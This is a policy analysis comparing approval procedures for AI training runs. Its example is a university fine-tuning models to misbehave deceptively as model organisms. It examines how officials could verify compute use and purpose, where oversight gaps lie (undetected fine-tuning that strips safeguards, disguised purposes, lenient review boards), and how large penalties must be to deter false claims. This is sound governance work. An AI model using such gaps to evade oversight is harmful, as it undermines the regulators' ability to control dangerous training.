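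Some trials can't start by default. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application (IND)* requires written permission for certain studies that enrol patients without their informed consent, such as people who arrive at a hospital unconscious. The FDA still has to decide within 30 days. An AI law could likewise require written permission for experiments that give tools to an unreleased frontier model.

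The HALT Fentanyl Act, which became law in July 2025, uses a similar default for some research on controlled drugs. It permanently placed fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I, the most restricted class, and made Schedule I substances easier to study. A scientist already registered for research on Schedule I or II drugs can start work on another Schedule I substance 30 days after notifying the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). This applies only if certain federal agencies conduct or fund the research, or if an active FDA application covers it. Scientists who aren't yet registered should get a decision within 45 days. The law is too new for good evidence on whether the DEA meets these deadlines or whether anyone has abused the procedure.

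The DEA can rely on another agency's review of a project's scientific purpose and check the grant or application number in minutes. An AI authority could likewise accept a federal research grant as evidence of purpose, which would help universities but not independent non-profits with private funding.

Default approval works only if reviewers read the applications in time. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* says that the process gives reviewers "little time to decide". If an AI authority is short of staff, a permit system makes researchers wait longer, while default approval lets some runs start without real review. That risk is reasonable for a $240 fine-tuning run but not for a run of 10^25 FLOP, so the default should apply only below a compute limit.

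### The Center for AI Policy's two-page form

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill also has a fast track for "high-concern" systems, which otherwise need a full permit. Ordinarily, a panel of three randomly chosen officials has 60 days to evaluate an application, with help from private technical experts. thezvi notes that the bill allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to meet this deadline. The fast-track form is less than two pages long. Uses that should qualify include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators.

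Green-Lowe, who headed the organisation when he wrote *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, says there that the bill explicitly exempts weather models. As thezvi reads the bill, developers of weather models would have to file the short form. The difference is small if the agency approves every form immediately, but a developer with a true exemption would not have to file anything.

thezvi's main objection is that the fast track depends on what a system is for, although its underlying capabilities matter more. Jules Robins, a reader thezvi quotes, adds that a model built for a narrow task may acquire broad abilities, since predicting supply and demand well could require forecasting much of what happens in the world. A dishonest developer could therefore describe a powerful general model as an economic forecasting tool.

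The fast track would do little for safety research. The examples thezvi gives are all products, not alignment or interpretability research. The bill would waive application fees for research, but a team making model organisms is more likely to worry about the wait. The team might not need a permit, because each of its runs uses far less than 10^24 FLOP. But if officials decided that "final training run" meant the base model's training, or that the model's abilities were close to the frontier, the team could need one permit to train each organism and another to keep its weights. Twelve experiments would then require 24 applications, plus one for the hardware.

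Knowingly making a false statement on an application would be a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Knowingly submitting an incomplete or misleading application would be a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. thezvi is unsure where to draw the line between the two, which matters to any researcher who leaves something out of a form.

### Delegated review

The authority can also let someone closer to the work decide. The United States does this for medical device studies that don't pose a significant risk. The sponsor explains to an institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants, why the device is low-risk. If the board agrees and approves the study, the sponsor can begin without applying to the FDA. If the board finds a significant risk, the sponsor has to apply. The FDA can also overrule a board's finding that the risk is low.

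A local board may decide quickly and know the researchers personally, but it can also be careless. In 2009 GAO reported that its undercover investigators had invented a company and a surgical gel to test three boards. One commercial board approved a human trial without checking the company's false claim that the FDA had already cleared the gel. The other two rejected the proposal as unsafe. Three boards are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the test shows that an applicant who can choose a board may eventually find a lenient one.

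Recent AI proposals would delegate some of the work to private auditors. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) bases permits on independent private audits. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the Great American AI Act draft would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation set up a system of independent organisations to examine how well companies reduce risks. These audits would not decide whether a training run may start. Auditors with that power would have a financial reason to approve their clients' projects.

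The authority can limit this problem by rechecking a random sample of approvals. Suppose a board wrongly approves 10% of its applications. If officials recheck 20 of them, the chance of finding at least one mistake is:

**1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%**

That is enough to identify a careless board without reading every file. A board of the university's own AI researchers would best understand its project's experiments, but at least one member should come from outside, because colleagues may be reluctant to refuse one another.

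### Approval of a whole programme

Programme approval has to cover runs that the team hasn't designed yet, so the authority sets limits and the team can change individual runs within them.

Drug research again offers a model. The FDA notes that studies may change significantly in direction or scope after they begin. A company that wants to add another trial to an existing application can start once it has sent the new plan to the FDA and a review board has approved it, without waiting another 30 days.

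The university could name its base model, the kinds of misbehaviour it will train, and where it will store the weights. It could also promise to keep the models off the internet and to use no more than 5 × 10^21 FLOP in total, which leaves room for eight or nine extra runs if some fail. An official would decide within 30 days. If approved, the university would send a short notice before each run and keep a log. If it lied, it would lose permission for every remaining run, which should deter it more than being refused a single run.

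### Work in a supervised facility

In a supervised facility, such as the public computing centers described earlier, the team applies for access, and its wait depends mostly on the queue. The operator can stop a job at the agreed limit, so understating a training run's size won't let a team exceed that limit, but the operator may still misjudge the project's purpose.

### What records can and cannot show

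Every procedure except the supervised facility relies on the developer's own description of the work. The table lists the main ways to check that description afterwards.

| Check | What it can show about size | What it can show about purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer records | Who rented computing, when and how much | Only the purpose the customer stated |
| Chip counts | The most compute an organisation could have used | Nothing |
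| Training logs | How much compute each declared run used | Whether the data and code fit the stated experiment |
| Audits and interviews | Whether the logs leave out any runs | What staff thought the work was for |
| Publication of results | What the team reports | Whether the team answered its research question |
| Cap on exempt compute | The most compute a developer can use under the exemption | Nothing |

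Two earlier bills would have required cloud companies to keep customer records, but neither would have covered the university. SB 1047 would have made operators record a customer's identity, business purpose, internet addresses and times of access, and keep the records for seven years. But the requirement applied only to clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips, and only when a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have required cloud companies and chip sellers to keep similar records, but only on foreign customers. A law that covered small fine-tuning runs would need records on far more people, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

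Chip counts are more useful for finding large projects than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A data centre half that size could still finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about two months.

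When inspectors know where the chips are, they can check how the owner used them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Suppose a university has 64 H100s, which provide 46,080 chip-hours in 30 days, and its verified logs account for 45,000 of them. At 40% of maximum speed, the rest could perform:

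**1,080 × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP**

This rules out a hidden run of 10^22 FLOP, but it leaves enough compute for six more fine-tuning runs like the university's, any of which could remove the safeguards from a strong model. Compute accounting is therefore good evidence against secret pretraining but not against secret fine-tuning.

An inspector also has to know that the register is accurate. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. They also consider limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. This would prevent many groups from being combined for one large training run, but still let them answer users' requests. They warn that most of the methods they review need years of development, and that it is probably difficult to detect training from a chip's power use when the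 owner is trying to hide it. Their main concern is cheating by governments with large budgets. Checking a university is easier, because inspectors can visit the laboratory and read the code.

The best evidence of a project's purpose comes from the people working on it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. An engineer who built a product labelled as research would know its real purpose. An auditor could ask several team members separately what they were testing and compare their answers with the application. This would be less reliable for a small team of friends.

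Publication also helps officials check a team's claims, but only after the training run. They can compare the paper with the original plan, much as the court did in the whaling case, and refuse the next application from a team that never reported on its stated question. Publishing results doesn't prove that research was the only purpose, since a company can also sell the model. A team that has built a dangerous model organism should be able to publish its findings without releasing the weights.

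Officials need to know less if each developer's total exempt compute is capped. Suppose the cap is 10^22 FLOP of new compute a year. The university's twelve runs use 2.9 × 10^21, so they fit. A company that falsely called a 10^25 run safety research would exceed the cap a thousandfold, so officials would not have to judge its motives. The cap has to count affiliates' compute, just as most of the revenue tests include affiliates. It would not stop a company from fine-tuning a strong commercial model about 40 times a year, because those runs are as small as the university's.

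California already treats ease of checking as a reason to prefer one definition over another. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists criteria for its recommendations on whom the state's frontier AI law should cover, including simplicity and whether people other than the developer can verify that the developer is covered. A compute cap meets both criteria much better than a test of purpose does.

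### How large the penalty has to be

A developer who cares only about money will be honest if lying costs more than it gains on average:

**chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false claim**

If a false claim is worth $200 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $2 billion to deter it. If the chance is 50%, the penalty only has to exceed $400 million. Nobody knows the chance of detection for AI training, and it probably differs greatly between a run on 10,000 chips and a run on eight.

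The fines in recent bills are far below this. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 capped the civil penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and at 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $200 million, the first fine would be at most $20 million. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most $2 million, or 1% of the gain in the example. The Great American AI Act draft sets a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. At that rate, even certain detection would not deter a developer who stood to gain $200 million, unless officials could count more than 200 separate violations.

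Confiscating the model as well, so that the developer loses the $200 million when caught, only lowers the fine needed to deter it from $2 billion to $1.8 billion, because it still keeps everything nine times out of ten. A company with $500 million in assets can't pay either fine, so a 10% chance of detection deters it only from gains below $50 million. To deter a gain of $200 million with a penalty of $500 million, officials would have to detect more than 40% of false claims. Prison terms and bans on future training can deter people whose company can't pay, which is the best argument for the harsh penalties in the Center for AI Policy's bill.

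However, a penalty large enough to deter a dishonest company can also scare off an honest university. If there is a 1% chance that officials will wrongly judge the university's declaration false, a $2 billion fine has an expected cost of $20 million, for a project that uses $2,880 of compute. The law should reserve large penalties for people who knew their statement was false, and scale fines to what the developer stood to gain. An honest mistake could lead to a correction and a temporary stop.

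Reducing the gain is often easier than raising the penalty. At the price used earlier, 10^22 FLOP costs about $10,000. If a company could make a hundred times that by misusing the capped exemption, it would gain $1 million. With a 10% chance of detection, a penalty above $10 million would deter it. This reasoning fails for someone who wants to fine-tune a model to help with a weapon, because the value of the model to them doesn't depend on the price of the compute.

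### The university's twelve runs under each procedure

The table applies each procedure to the university's project. The assumed waits are two weeks for a local board, 30 days for the authority and 90 days for access to a supervised facility. The last column shows what a dishonest company could do under the same procedure if exempt compute were uncapped.

| Procedure | What the team files | Who decides | Length of project | What a dishonest company could do |
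|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | One declaration | The team | 36 weeks | Finish a large run before anyone looks |
| Notice before each run | Twelve notices | Nobody, unless officials intervene | 36 weeks | Finish a large run unless inspectors act quickly |
| Default approval of each run | Twelve applications | The authority, or nobody if it is silent | 87 weeks | Hide the real purpose in a plausible application |
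| Delegated review of each run | Twelve applications | A local board | 60 weeks | Look for a lenient board |
| Approval of the programme | One application and twelve notices | The authority | 40 weeks | Exceed the agreed limits between inspections |
| Supervised facility | One application for access | The facility's operator | 49 weeks | Disguise the purpose, but not the size |

A stricter procedure can be faster. Programme approval gives the authority more control than default approval of each run, because it sets limits for all the work, and the project finishes 47 weeks sooner. If each run were reviewed separately, officials would learn little from the twelfth application that they hadn't learned from the first. Even if the authority objected once and the team took two weeks to answer, programme approval would take 47 weeks in total.

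Notice is better than self-certification for this project. It adds a few minutes of work to each run but no waiting, and it gives inspectors a chance to visit. But if notices had to arrive a week in advance, the project would take 48 weeks, longer than with programme approval.

For these runs, it is probably enough for the team to notify the authority and stay under a compute cap. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the base model and do the same fine-tuning, so a long review at one university prevents very little. If a company lent the team unreleased weights, the 13 extra weeks for a supervised facility would be easier to justify, because the operator could keep the weights inside the facility. If the team wanted to give its deceptive models internet access, the authority should examine that experiment separately and approve it in writing before it starts.
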